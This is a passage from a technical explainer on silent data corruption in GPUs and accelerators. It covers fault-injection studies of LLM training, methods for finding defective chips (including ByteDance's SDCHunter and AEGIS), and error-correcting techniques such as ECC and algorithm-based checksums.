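The team then compared the gradients and reset the weights after every step. In the worst case, the norm of the error was 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient.

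Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate while training a model with about 8 billion weights for 2,500 steps. The loss stayed practically identical to the healthy server's, but the two models' weights drifted steadily apart. The drift was similarly fast on most servers, although some servers made far more errors than others. The researchers infer that an error merely pushes the run onto a different path and that ordinary training then drives the two models apart, which makes the size of the drift a poor measure of damage.

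*Fine-tuning*, which continues the training of an existing model on a narrower task, gave more varied results. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of questions, for a total of 90 runs on defective servers. In 28 runs, the model gave exactly the same answers as the model fine-tuned on the healthy server. In 60, some answers changed but accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the healthy server's model, and in the other two, the model scored 0%.

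Both failures occurred on the same server. In one, on a reading test called CosmosQA, the loss jumped too late in the run to recover. On two other servers it jumped earlier and recovered. Guessing would score about 25% on this test, so the ruined model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

Shuffling the training data differently also changes a model's answers, even on healthy hardware. On five of the six tasks, the defects changed no more answers than reshuffling did, excluding the two ruined models. On the sixth, ScienceQA, reshuffling changed 14.6% of the answers, while six defective servers changed more, up to 21.5%.

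#### The same defects under different settings

In a follow-up, three of the four researchers trained a smaller model from scratch on 12 defective servers and varied the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each weight change. At a moderate rate, the worst final loss was 0.17% higher than on a healthy server. At ten times that rate, training diverged on one server, and five servers counted as clearly worse.

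The stage of training also mattered. Training programs usually start with a *warm-up*, in which they gradually raise the learning rate. When the researchers resumed training at the same high rate from a checkpoint that a healthy server had produced after the warm-up, the worst loss was just 0.05% higher.

One server trained the standard model without error but produced NaNs when training a wider one. The wider model's run diverged even when the researchers skipped the steps with NaNs. They suggest that the wider model may have used the hardware more fully or produced more extreme numbers.

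### Errors in the forward and backward passes

Researchers can't choose where a real defect occurs, so they inject faults to compare locations. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained LLaMA-type models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU. They flipped bits in the inputs of the GPU's matrix-multiply instructions and restored the bits afterwards.

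Only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the loss. Faults in the forward pass sometimes caused a brief spike, but almost all lasting increases came from faults in the backward pass. These raised the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹, and in some runs to infinity.

Gradient clipping prevents much of the damage, but not all of it. In a model with 60 million weights and a gradient norm of 1, the gradient for a typical weight is about 0.00013. If one wrong gradient dominates the norm, clipping at a limit of 1 reduces it to about 1, which is still nearly 8,000 times the typical size. Clipping also shrinks the correct gradients to almost nothing for that step.

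Clipping fails differently when the norm is infinite. A single gradient above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ can make the norm infinite, because the gradient's square is too large for FP32. The program then multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by infinity, which is zero. In a large cluster, this would waste that step's work on all the accelerators, as Altenbernd and colleagues point out.

The optimiser determines how long the damage lasts. Altenbernd and colleagues used AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight. Leaving out some small corrections, it calculates

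m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × g²

change in weight = −learning rate × m / √v

where g is the gradient. Suppose g is enormous in one step. Then m is about 0.1g and √v about 0.032g, so the weight changes by about 3.2 times the learning rate, no matter how large g was. The average m fades within a few dozen steps, but v takes thousands. If g was 1,000 times its usual size, v would still be about double its normal value 6,900 steps later, and the weight would learn too slowly all that time. Without clipping, v can also become infinite, which freezes the weight permanently. Training then stalled completely in one of the experiments.

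Tyagi and colleagues found faults in the forward pass much more harmful. Faults in layer outputs or input gradients crashed about 60% of runs at comparable fault rates, while faults in weight gradients did little harm. Much of the difference between the two studies is probably due to how they injected faults. Tyagi and colleagues corrupted patterns of values in the layer outputs, sometimes at every step, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues, when comparing locations, flipped individual input bits in about one step in ten.

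The team says weight gradients are robust to errors partly because the exchange averages them over 16 GPUs. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because in data parallelism the other errors also reach the shared weights only through averaged gradients. Another reason is probably that an error in one layer's weight gradient affects only that layer, while the other errors spread to many layers before the gradients are averaged.

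#### Small spikes with lasting effects

The size of the first disturbance does not predict the lasting damage. Xia and colleagues corrupted different parts of two Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with 124 million and 135 million weights. They flipped four bits in each of 100,000 values in 1% of the training steps, then recorded the largest change in loss and the change at the end of training.

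In the forward pass, errors in attention's values and in the layers after attention caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys caused smaller jumps but the largest final changes. Softmax makes these errors hard to spot, but the model still learns from them. In the backward pass, the location of the error hardly mattered.

### Why exponent flips enlarge small gradients

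Xia and colleagues argue that the backward pass is vulnerable because most gradients are small. A BF16 number between 1 and 2 has the exponent 127, or 01111111 in binary. Flipping any of the seven lower exponent bits turns a 1 into a 0 and shrinks the number. Smaller numbers have more zeros in their exponents, so a flip is more likely to turn a 0 into a 1 and enlarge the number.

For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, is stored with the exponent 107, or 01101011. Flipping the bit worth 16 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the gradient by 65,536, to 0.0625. A gradient that grows this much can dominate the update, whereas shrinking a gradient removes only a small contribution.

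The proposed remedy is *loss scaling*, which engineers already use to keep small FP16 gradients from rounding to zero. The program multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, or 32,768, before the backward pass. This multiplies every gradient by the same factor and adds 15 to its exponent. The program then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before clipping them, so the update is unchanged if no fault occurs.

In the example, the exponent rises to 122, or 01111010. The same flip now turns a 1 into a 0 and divides the gradient by 65,536 instead of multiplying it. Any gradient between 2⁻³⁰ and 2⁻¹⁵ moves into the range where no flip below the top exponent bit can enlarge it by a factor of more than 256.

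A flip in the top exponent bit is still dangerous after scaling, because that bit is still 0. The flip makes the gradient so large that it often becomes infinite, which a program can detect. Too large a scale would make even correct gradients overflow, so the team chooses the scale from the exponents in fault-free steps. On saved checkpoints of the model Pythia-1B, a scale of 2¹⁵ remained suitable from step 4,000 to step 78,000, and 2¹³ from then until training ended at step 143,000.

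### Rare faults, frequent faults and number formats

Altenbernd and colleagues measured how the damage depends on the fault rate. They repeatedly injected the same harmful flip into the backward pass of the 60-million-weight model and recorded the loss after 1,000 steps.

| Steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

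A single fault that lasted one step made no measurable difference, but one that lasted nine steps raised the loss to 4.35. The optimiser can apparently recover if there are enough steps between faults.

Tyagi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2, an older language model, with 124 or 355 million weights. They collected over 6,000 patterns of wrong values from their simulated H100 faults and reproduced them on one of 16 GPUs during training. Perplexity stayed normal when the fault occurred in up to 1% of steps and worsened at rates of 5% and above. Faults that began early in training did more damage than later ones.

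The number format affected how a run failed. The outcomes for the smaller model are listed below. "Unchanged" means the final perplexity was within 1% of the fault-free value.

| Format | Unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

These percentages depend on the fault rates the team chose, so they don't predict how often a real defective GPU would ruin a run.

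Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because perplexity varied least among the runs that finished, but FP8 also had the most crashes. Which measure matters more depends on whether the operator is more worried about crashes or about degraded models. A crash wastes time but is obvious, whereas a run that finishes with a worse model may go unnoticed. In FP16, some runs finished with a perplexity about 600% above normal.

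A flip in the top exponent bit often leaves a small FP16 number finite, while in BF16 it makes the number so large that later calculations can easily overflow. This is a better explanation for FP16's large but finite errors than the one the researchers give, a wide range of values, because FP16 has a much narrower range than BF16.

### Detecting harmful steps and repeating them

The simplest protection is to skip a step if the loss is infinite or NaN. In the GPT-2 tests, this turned many crashes into brief spikes, but it did not catch wrong values that remained finite.

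Altenbernd and colleagues instead watch the size of the weight changes. In each step, their program finds the group of weights with the largest typical change and compares this change with that of the previous step. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds

20 × normal difference / √(increase in gradient norm)

The program measures the normal difference during warm-up. It sets the threshold at twice that difference if the gradient norm rises by 100, and at 20 times that difference if the norm rises by 1. After an alarm, the program repeats the step.

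The tests ran for 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps that lasted one to five steps. Without protection, the final loss rose by 2.5% to 3.7%, depending on the model, and each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. With repetition, the loss returned to its fault-free value. Monitoring slowed training by about 1%.

TrainSDC, Xia and colleagues' protection method, combines loss scaling with two checks in the forward pass. It computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. In four of the layers, it also checks whether the numbers grow by an unusual amount on one GPU compared with the others, and it repeats the step after an alarm. The team compared several methods on Llama 3.2-1B for about 800 steps, with faults at nearly every step.

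| Protection | Slowdown | Rise in perplexity, 10 wrong values per fault | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 wrong values per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.04 | Training diverged |
| Check for infinity and NaN | About 0% | 4.04 | 28.6 |
| Detector by Altenbernd and colleagues | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | About 0 | 0.17 |

On another model, Qwen3-0.6B, TrainSDC slowed training by 6.76%. When each fault produced 10 wrong values, loss scaling alone would have prevented most of the damage on both models.

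The Altenbernd detector caused a 12.1% slowdown, far above the 1% its developers measured. The detector has to examine all the weights once per step, however much text the step covers, so it adds proportionally more time when steps are short. This may explain part of the gap. The implementations may also differ.

TrainSDC still misses many errors. It detected about 42% of the faults in the forward pass when each fault produced 10 wrong values, and about 82% when each produced 100,000. Many of the missed faults were in the attention scores and shares, which the model computes after the queries and keys. TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

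Both teams switched the faults off while repeating a step. This is reasonable for a particle strike but not for a defective multiplier, which may make the same mistake again. A defective multiplier could also make the same error in both calculations of the queries and keys, and the fingerprints would then match.

Ma and colleagues used checksums to check matrix multiplications, but the checksums raised frequent alarms on only one of the 15 defective servers. They may have missed errors that were smaller than the tolerance for normal rounding or that occurred in other operations. Computing the checksums also left the accelerators less busy, which may have made errors rarer. The researchers suggest adding a set of accelerators that repeats a different group's work at each step and compares the gradients, but they have not tested this.

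### Robust in one study, divergent in another

The studies seem to disagree about whether training tolerates faults, but they tested very different faults.

| Study | Faults | Largest model trained from scratch | Result without special protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Real defects, with gradient errors of at most 5.1% | About 8 billion weights | Loss unchanged, but 2 of 90 fine-tuned models ruined |
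| Altenbernd and colleagues, longest test | Exponent flips in sensitive places, about once per 100 steps | 1.3 billion | Loss 2.5% to 3.7% higher |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Simulated permanent defects in 0.1% to 100% of steps | 355 million | 57% to 76% of runs unchanged |
| Xia and colleagues, main test | Random flips in 10 or 100,000 values at practically every step | About 1 billion | Higher perplexity or divergence |

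The studies disagree mostly because their errors differed in rate and size. Some of the servers that Ma and colleagues tested made errors at almost every step, but these errors barely changed the gradient. Altenbernd and colleagues injected fewer errors, but chose bits and locations where each one did a lot of damage. That choice also explains why faults in 1% of steps were harmful in their long test but harmless in GPT-2, where the location varied. An isolated particle strike will therefore probably do no lasting harm, but a GPU that makes large errors every few steps can ruin a run.

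It is less certain that these results hold for the largest models. Using more accelerators dilutes a finite error further, and 16,384 of them reduce it about 1,000 times as much as 16 do. But the follow-up suggests that wider models can trigger defects that smaller ones do not. The experiments were also short. Among the first three kinds of test in the table, those that report a step count ran for at most 10,000 steps, while Llama 3's engineers counted six silent errors over 54 days of training.

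### Changes in the finished model

Altenbernd and colleagues measured only the loss and internal quantities such as gradients, but the other studies also show changes in what a model predicts or answers. In Xia and colleagues' tests with 10 wrong values per fault, the unprotected Llama model's most likely next token differed from the fault-free model's in 5.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% with TrainSDC.

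Tyagi and colleagues tested their larger GPT-2 models on filling in missing words and working out what a pronoun refers to. Some models with nearly normal perplexity still scored lower than the fault-free model. A small drop is weak evidence of damage, because reshuffling the data alone moved Mistral's accuracy on ScienceQA from 84.2% to 87.9%. The two fine-tuned models that scored 0% are much clearer evidence.

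None of these studies tested safety behaviour, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Developers often train this behaviour through fine-tuning, the stage at which Ma and colleagues saw models fail completely. Unlike a complete failure, a slight drop in how often a model refuses such requests would be hard to spot, and a normal loss curve would not rule it out. Developers therefore need to run their safety tests on the final weights, not on an earlier checkpoint.

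## Finding the defective chip

When a GPU silently corrupts a training run, the operator has to find it among thousands of others. The work usually follows this order:

1. Test every chip before it starts work.
2. Keep testing in service, because some defects appear later.
3. Notice an anomaly, such as a crash or a jump in the loss.
4. Work out whether hardware or software caused it.
5. Locate the device.
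6. Remove it.
7. Decide which checkpoints to trust, and restart from one of them.

### Screening a fleet

*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that Meta's servers go through. The company that assembles the racks tests them for a few days to a week, and Meta then runs its own tests for a few hours to two days. Operators used to do no further testing after that. But one device, on which Meta's engineers ran the same calculation every day, gave correct answers for six months and then failed.

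In Google's figures for one widely used type of server, the early tests caught few of the defective machines. Each row of this table from Mitra and colleagues counts only the defective machines that the methods in the rows above missed.

| How Google found the machine | Share of defective machines |
|---|---|
| A few days of tests after installation, before any real work | 12% |
| Tests in service, during idle time or maintenance | 29% |
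| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into application programs | 10% |

Meta tests the machines in its fleet with two tools. Fleetscanner runs calculations with known answers for some minutes when a machine is already out of service for a repair or a software upgrade. According to Meta, it covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs alongside normal work in bursts of milliseconds to seconds and covers the fleet within days. Its tests must be short and light enough not to slow the applications.

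Fleetscanner and Ripple catch partly different defects. For one family of defects, VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* reports that Fleetscanner found 93%, including 23% that Ripple could not reach, while Ripple found 7% that Fleetscanner missed. Both tools could find the other 70%, which took Fleetscanner six months and Ripple 15 days. These shares add up to 100%, so they probably count only defects that at least one of the tools found, and Fleetscanner's share of all defects may be lower than 93%.

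Engineers can also identify a bad processor from its crashes. Google suspects a core if the operating system crashes at least five times in 30 days, at least 80% of the crashes occur on that core, and they involve at least three different functions. A software bug tends to crash the same function on many cores. In later tests, over 70% of the suspected cores produced silent errors, and fewer than 10% appeared healthy. Meta's Hardware Sentinel, which also looks for software exceptions concentrated on one core, outperformed Meta's testing tools by 41%. It did much worse on GPUs at ByteDance, finding only 17.5% of the defective ones.

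### How long a test has to run

A defective chip may pass a test simply because it made no error that time. If it errs in a share p of test runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one error in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching the chip, the operator needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

runs, rounded up. The last column assumes that each run takes ten seconds.

| Share of runs with an error | Runs needed | Time |
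|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3.5 days |

Real defects can cause errors even less often. Google added checks to thousands of training jobs and found that the median defective accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 1,090 hours. At that rate, a three-day test would have about a 6% chance of catching the chip, and a 95% chance would take about 136 days of testing. Good test programs can do better by concentrating on calculations that are likely to fail, but the low error rate helps explain why Google's first few days of testing found only 12% of the bad machines.

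A longer test doesn't help if it never uses the inputs that trigger the defect. The formula assumes every run has the same chance of exposing the error, but for some defects that chance is zero until the temperature or the data changes.

### ByteDance's defective GPUs

Standard tests often use inputs that don't expose the defect. Of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, 10 failed offline tests that used real training programs, and the other 13 were found during training jobs. Synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the company's confirmed defective GPUs. GPU-Burn, which repeats large matrix multiplications, found 20%, and hardware diagnostic tools found 30%. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs that make errors more likely to show, found 37.5%.

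Only four of the 23 GPUs made their first detected error in an ordinary matrix multiplication. The others first failed in operations such as attention, normalisation or the steps that distribute tokens to experts. One GPU made errors in FP32 matrix multiplication only when the input values fell within certain ranges, and those errors were smaller than 0.001.

Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after around a year. ECC counts and temperatures did not predict these cases. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made them more often over time.

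#### Ten restarts from one checkpoint

ByteDance's engineers noticed one defect when the loss jumped during training. They restarted the job from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, for ten runs in all. The loss jumped in runs 1 and 2 but not in runs 3 and 4. It jumped again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at completely different steps from before.

A bug in the program would typically appear at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They stopped training, took the affected servers offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective. Someone who had changed a line of code before run 3 might have seen the two clean runs in the middle and wrongly concluded that the change had fixed the problem. If each run has a 60% chance of a jump, two runs in a row will be clean 16% of the time even without a fix.

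The two crashes described earlier, a shape mismatch and an illegal memory access, misled engineers in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug and consider the hardware only after ruling out everything else.

### Making two runs comparable

If a healthy GPU repeats a calculation and gets a different result, the first GPU is not necessarily defective. Two healthy GPUs often get different results, because they may add numbers in different orders and round after each addition. In FP32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A failed network card can also change the order in which thousands of GPUs add up their gradients.

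*Deterministic training* removes these differences. The program records its random choices so that it can repeat them, and it fixes the order of every addition on the GPUs and across the network. Healthy hardware then produces the same bits every time. ByteDance keeps these settings on during normal training, because a replay under different settings might not trigger the defect. The settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%, but the company had to rewrite some GPU operations by hand.

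Meta uses the same term for a simpler check, in which a cluster trains a known model for a few steps to see whether anything goes wrong. This check misses defects that appear only with certain data. To locate a GPU that produces NaNs, Meta repeats short training runs on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster. Finding one eight-GPU server among 10,000 GPUs would take about 11 rounds of halving if the error recurs in each round. The method is less suited to small errors, because in ByteDance's tests, changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

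### SDCHunter

ByteDance's diagnosis system, SDCHunter, avoids this problem by keeping each copy of the model unchanged. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so a group of GPUs holds each copy. Within the group, the first layers run on some GPUs and later layers on others, an arrangement called *pipeline parallelism*. Many such groups normally train side by side on different text. After an anomaly, SDCHunter works as follows:

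1. It restores a recent checkpoint and divides the groups into two halves.
2. It gives both halves identical data, so each group has a counterpart that should produce the same numbers.
3. Wherever one set of layers passes its results to the next, it calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the tensor.
4. It compares the hashes of the two counterparts. If they differ and it is unclear which group is wrong, a third copy on spare healthy machines settles the question.
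5. It removes the suspect group's machines, and training resumes from a checkpoint.
6. Away from the running job, it replays the problematic step on the suspect group and on a healthy group. This time it hashes every intermediate tensor, and the first mismatch identifies the operation and the GPU.
7. It repeats the calculation on that GPU until the error recurs.

Hashing only at the boundaries slowed training by 1.1% to 3.9% in tests with 128 and 512 GPUs. Checking the output of every operation made a run take almost eight times as long. Heavy monitoring can also hide the defect, because it changes the timing of the calculation. Two of ByteDance's defective GPUs made fewer errors while engineers monitored them closely.

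SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents. Training resumed within an hour of isolating the suspect group, and finding the exact GPU took less than another hour, compared with several days previously. Zheng and colleagues estimate that with the previous replay method, finding a GPU whose errors become visible once in 10,000 steps would take about as much computing as 2.9 complete training runs.

The study reports that SDCHunter found 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs, but this is weak evidence because SDCHunter itself identified those 40 GPUs. The test with artificial errors is better evidence. SDCHunter detected 91% of them, after three steps on average, while monitoring the loss detected 16%, after 127 steps.

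Rare errors remain difficult to detect. The first comparison replays fewer than 100 steps. Replaying 100 steps would expose a GPU that errs in 1% of steps about 63% of the time, but one that errs in 0.01% of steps only about 1% of the time. Zheng and colleagues report error rates from 100% of replays down to one in 100 million. The lowest rate probably refers to single operations, which a GPU can repeat very quickly. It can't refer to whole training steps, because 100 million of them would take over three years even at one second each.

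### AEGIS

SDCHunter starts only when someone notices an anomaly, whereas AEGIS, another ByteDance system, checks calculations throughout training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of check.

The first uses calculations that the program repeats anyway. To save memory, training programs often discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. In deterministic training, both results should be identical, so AEGIS compares their fingerprints. Both calculations run on the same GPU, so a defect that always produced the same wrong answer would go undetected. None of the defects that Lei and colleagues found was that consistent. One GPU, for example, disrupted only one of 50 identical training runs.

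The second kind of check compares totals. In the backward pass of attention, the gradient of the values is

dV = PᵀdO

where dO is the gradient of the attention output and P contains the attention shares. Each row of P adds up to 1, so each column of dV must have the same total as the matching column of dO. AEGIS checks matrix multiplications with similar totals. Rounding to BF16 would hide most errors, so it adds up the more precise FP32 results before the GPU rounds them. With totals of the BF16 results, an error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger to be detected as reliably. When two totals differ too much, AEGIS repeats the suspicious calculation later, while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data.

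In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of that period and five in the second, as the operators removed bad GPUs. Other tests found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the operations AEGIS checks.

Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a training loss of NaN. The Llama 3 estimate of 283 FIT counts only the six silent errors that interrupted training. If the same ratio applied there, the total would be about 36 errors, or roughly 1,700 FIT. This is a rough guess, because Meta may notice a different share of errors. ByteDance's 18 incidents correspond to about 514 FIT, among GPUs that had already passed strict stress tests.

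Lei and colleagues also trained models ten times on each of eight machines that had made silent errors. AEGIS detected all eight, while the vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendor because the eight machines had passed stress tests before entering service, so machines with easily detected faults had already been removed. In earlier work, the vendor's tests had found about 70% of faulty GPUs.

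In one of the eight, a memory fault changed a single bit of a stored number between the forward and backward passes, and ECC did not report it. Zheng and colleagues had ruled out memory as the source of their cases because ECC protects it. The AEGIS case shows that this assumption isn't always safe, even within the same company.

| | SDCHunter | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | After an anomaly | Throughout training |
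| What it compares | Two groups of GPUs with the same data | Repeated calculations and totals |
| Slowdown | 1.1% to 3.9% | 0.86% when checking a sample of totals, up to 2.6% when checking all |
| Found in production | 40 defective GPUs | 13 defective GPUs |
| Main weakness | Needs a visible anomaly and an error that recurs | Misses errors in operations it doesn't check |

### Removing the chip and choosing a checkpoint

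A suspect GPU should not return to service just because it passes a test. Lei and colleagues restarted one faulty GPU, which then passed every offline test. A month later it made silent errors again, and the diagnostic tool reported the same memory fault as before. Zheng and colleagues recommend saving the exact calculation that triggered the alarm and using it as the test.

Manufacturers often cannot confirm the defect either. Google sends back fewer than 10% of its defective chips, choosing those that seem most worth investigating. The manufacturers could not reproduce a fault in 36% of the returned chips, and another 7% were damaged in transit. Some of the 36% may not be defective, because Google sometimes returns several chips when it can't tell which one failed.

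The operator must also decide which checkpoint to restart from. The latest one is safe only if the chip had made no harmful error before the program saved it. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a GPU whose errors become visible once in 10,000 steps may contaminate ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices. With deterministic training, the operator can check a checkpoint by starting from an older, trusted one and repeating the steps between them on healthy machines. If the result matches the newer checkpoint bit for bit, the newer checkpoint is clean. But the check takes as much computing as training those steps again, so it is often simpler to continue from the older checkpoint.

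A system such as AEGIS narrows the choice of checkpoint because it reports the step at which it found a mismatch, although the GPU may have made earlier errors in unchecked operations. If nothing indicates when the errors began, the safest choice is a checkpoint from before the GPU joined the job. Going back that far may waste weeks of work, and many small errors do no lasting harm, so operators may reasonably accept the risk of a later one and test the finished model more thoroughly.

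### Services without a loss curve

A service that answers users' requests has no training loss to monitor, and usually has no correct answer to check its output against. A language model's output is also partly random, so two healthy servers may answer the same question differently. Meta warns that one defective device can give wrong results to thousands of users, and that tracing the error requires costly measurements at each stage of the calculation.

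Software faults can look the same from outside. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its Claude models gave worse answers for several weeks in August and September 2025. The company found three software faults and no defective chips:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, at first, and 16% in the worst hour.
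- A wrong setting on Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.
- A bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code for the TPU, sometimes made the model overlook the most likely token.

Several symptoms resembled those of a defective chip. One bad server among 125 would also spoil 0.8% of the answers. The routing system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. ByteDance's defective GPUs had also behaved differently under close monitoring.

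The best way to tell a defective chip from a compiler bug is to run the same program with the same inputs on several devices of the same type. A defective chip will eventually give a different result from the others, while a compiler bug gives the same wrong answer on all of them. Comparing different types of chip can be misleading. The operation behind Anthropic's compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, which could have made the TPUs look defective. Even a mismatch between identical devices does not prove that one is defective. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a bug in the training software had written data outside its array.

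Anthropic's quality tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. To catch hardware faults, these tests must cover every server, since an average over thousands of servers would hide a single bad one.

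An operator can send each server fixed prompts, with the random choice of words switched off, and compare the internal scores with stored results. This reveals small errors even when the text stays the same, but rare errors still take a long time to catch. If a server corrupts one answer in 10,000 and receives one test prompt a minute, the operator needs about 21 days of testing for a 95% chance of catching it. Repeating a sample of real requests on a second server tests more varied inputs but uses more computing. Meta also records the normal range of each artificial neuron's output and looks for unusual values in a sample of requests, a method that finds large errors better than small ones.

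The warehouse robot has no second server, but it can process stored images while it charges and compare the results with reference values. If each charge leaves time for 1,000 images, the robot would need about 30 charges to have a 95% chance of finding a defect that corrupts one image in 10,000. Finding the defect would take longer if the accelerator fails only when it is hot from driving.

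## Detecting and correcting errors during operation

Finding a defective chip can take weeks, and a particle strike causes errors without leaving a defective chip, so a system also needs checks that catch errors during operation. These checks can cover stored data, the arithmetic, the range of the values or the whole computation. The simplest add almost no overhead, while the most thorough double or triple the hardware. None of them detects a result that never arrives, so the system also needs a watchdog and a deadline monitor.

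### Stored data

The usual ECC scheme for memory is called SEC-DED, for single-error correction and double-error detection. A small version shows how it finds a wrong bit. It stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit keeps the number of 1s in its group even:

- Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
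- Check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

For the data 1011, the stored word is 0110011. If position 6 flips, the groups covered by check bits 2 and 4 each contain an odd number of 1s, and adding 2 and 4 gives the position of the error. An eighth bit keeps the total number of 1s in the word even. After two flips the total is still even but at least one group is odd, so the controller detects an error it can't correct. Three flips make the total odd, just as one flip does, so the controller treats them as a single error. If positions 5, 6 and 7 flip, for example, only the group covered by check bit 4 is odd, and the controller flips position 4, which was correct.

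An error-correcting code (ECC) with 8 check bits for every 64 data bits takes 12.5% more memory. It corrects a value as the program reads it, with almost no delay. One particle can flip several neighbouring cells, so designers often assign neighbouring cells to different words. Each word then has only one wrong bit, which the code can correct. Angione and colleagues warn that newer chips have more multi-bit flips that today's codes can't handle. They also cite a study of a small processor core in which ECC was less effective against signals that arrive slightly late than against particle strikes.

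DDR5 memory chips also have their own ECC. It doesn't report its corrections or protect data on the way to the processor, so it doesn't replace ECC in the memory controller.

#### Scrubbing

A flipped bit that no program reads can stay in memory until a second bit flips in the same word. *Scrubbing* prevents this by reading the whole memory at regular intervals and writing back the corrected values.

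How much it helps depends on how often bits flip. Suppose the warehouse robot has 8 GB of memory, which is a billion 64-bit words, and one random bit flips each day. The formula n²/2m from the Rowhammer calculation gives the chance that two flips meet in one word during a year without scrubbing:

365² / (2 × 10⁹) = 0.007%

Scrubbing adds little in this case. It matters more in orbit, where bit flips are frequent, or when one area of a memory chip is failing. It also exposes failing cells before the program uses them.

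#### Weight checksums

The weight checksums described as a defence against tampering also catch random errors. If a checksum no longer matches, the program reloads the weights from storage. Checksums are useful on cheap hardware without ECC, and they catch many of the multi-bit errors that ECC misses.

If the robot's vision model has 25 million 8-bit weights, checking all of them before each of the ten images per second means reading 250 MB per second, or 0.5% of the bandwidth of a 50 GB per second memory. Checking a tenth of the weights per image would reduce this to 0.05%, but the model could then use a wrong weight for up to a second, while the robot travels 1.5 metres. Neither method detects errors in activations or in copies of weights that are corrupted inside the accelerator.

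ECC and checksums only show that a value has stayed the same since the system calculated the code. If a robot calculates the checksum after loading the weights, weights corrupted during loading get a valid checksum. The developer should therefore calculate the checksum on the machine where the model passed its tests and ship it with the weights. This checksum will still match if a fault during training damaged the weights, so only tests of the model itself can reveal such damage.

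### Checking a multiplication with sums

A program can't store an error-detecting code for the result of a multiplication before it knows the result. For matrices, however, it can predict the row and column sums of the result with little computation. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, turned this into a method that engineers now call ABFT.

To multiply A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the program first adds up each column of A and appends the sums as a third row, [4, 6]. It then adds up each row of B and appends the sums, 11 and 15, as a third column. Finally, it multiplies the enlarged matrices as usual.

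| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The checksum 93 is calculated separately from 43 and 50, as 3 × 11 + 4 × 15, but it must equal their sum. Suppose the bit worth 32 flips and 50 becomes 18. Row 2 now adds up to 61 instead of 93, and column 2 to 40 instead of 72. Both sums are 32 too low, so the error must be where the row and column cross, and adding 32 there restores the 50.

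A program can also locate an error from row sums alone if it keeps a second, weighted sum for each row, in which the first value counts once, the second twice and so on. For row 2 the weighted sum should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but with the error it is 79. Dividing the weighted shortfall of 64 by the plain shortfall of 32 gives 2, the position of the wrong value.

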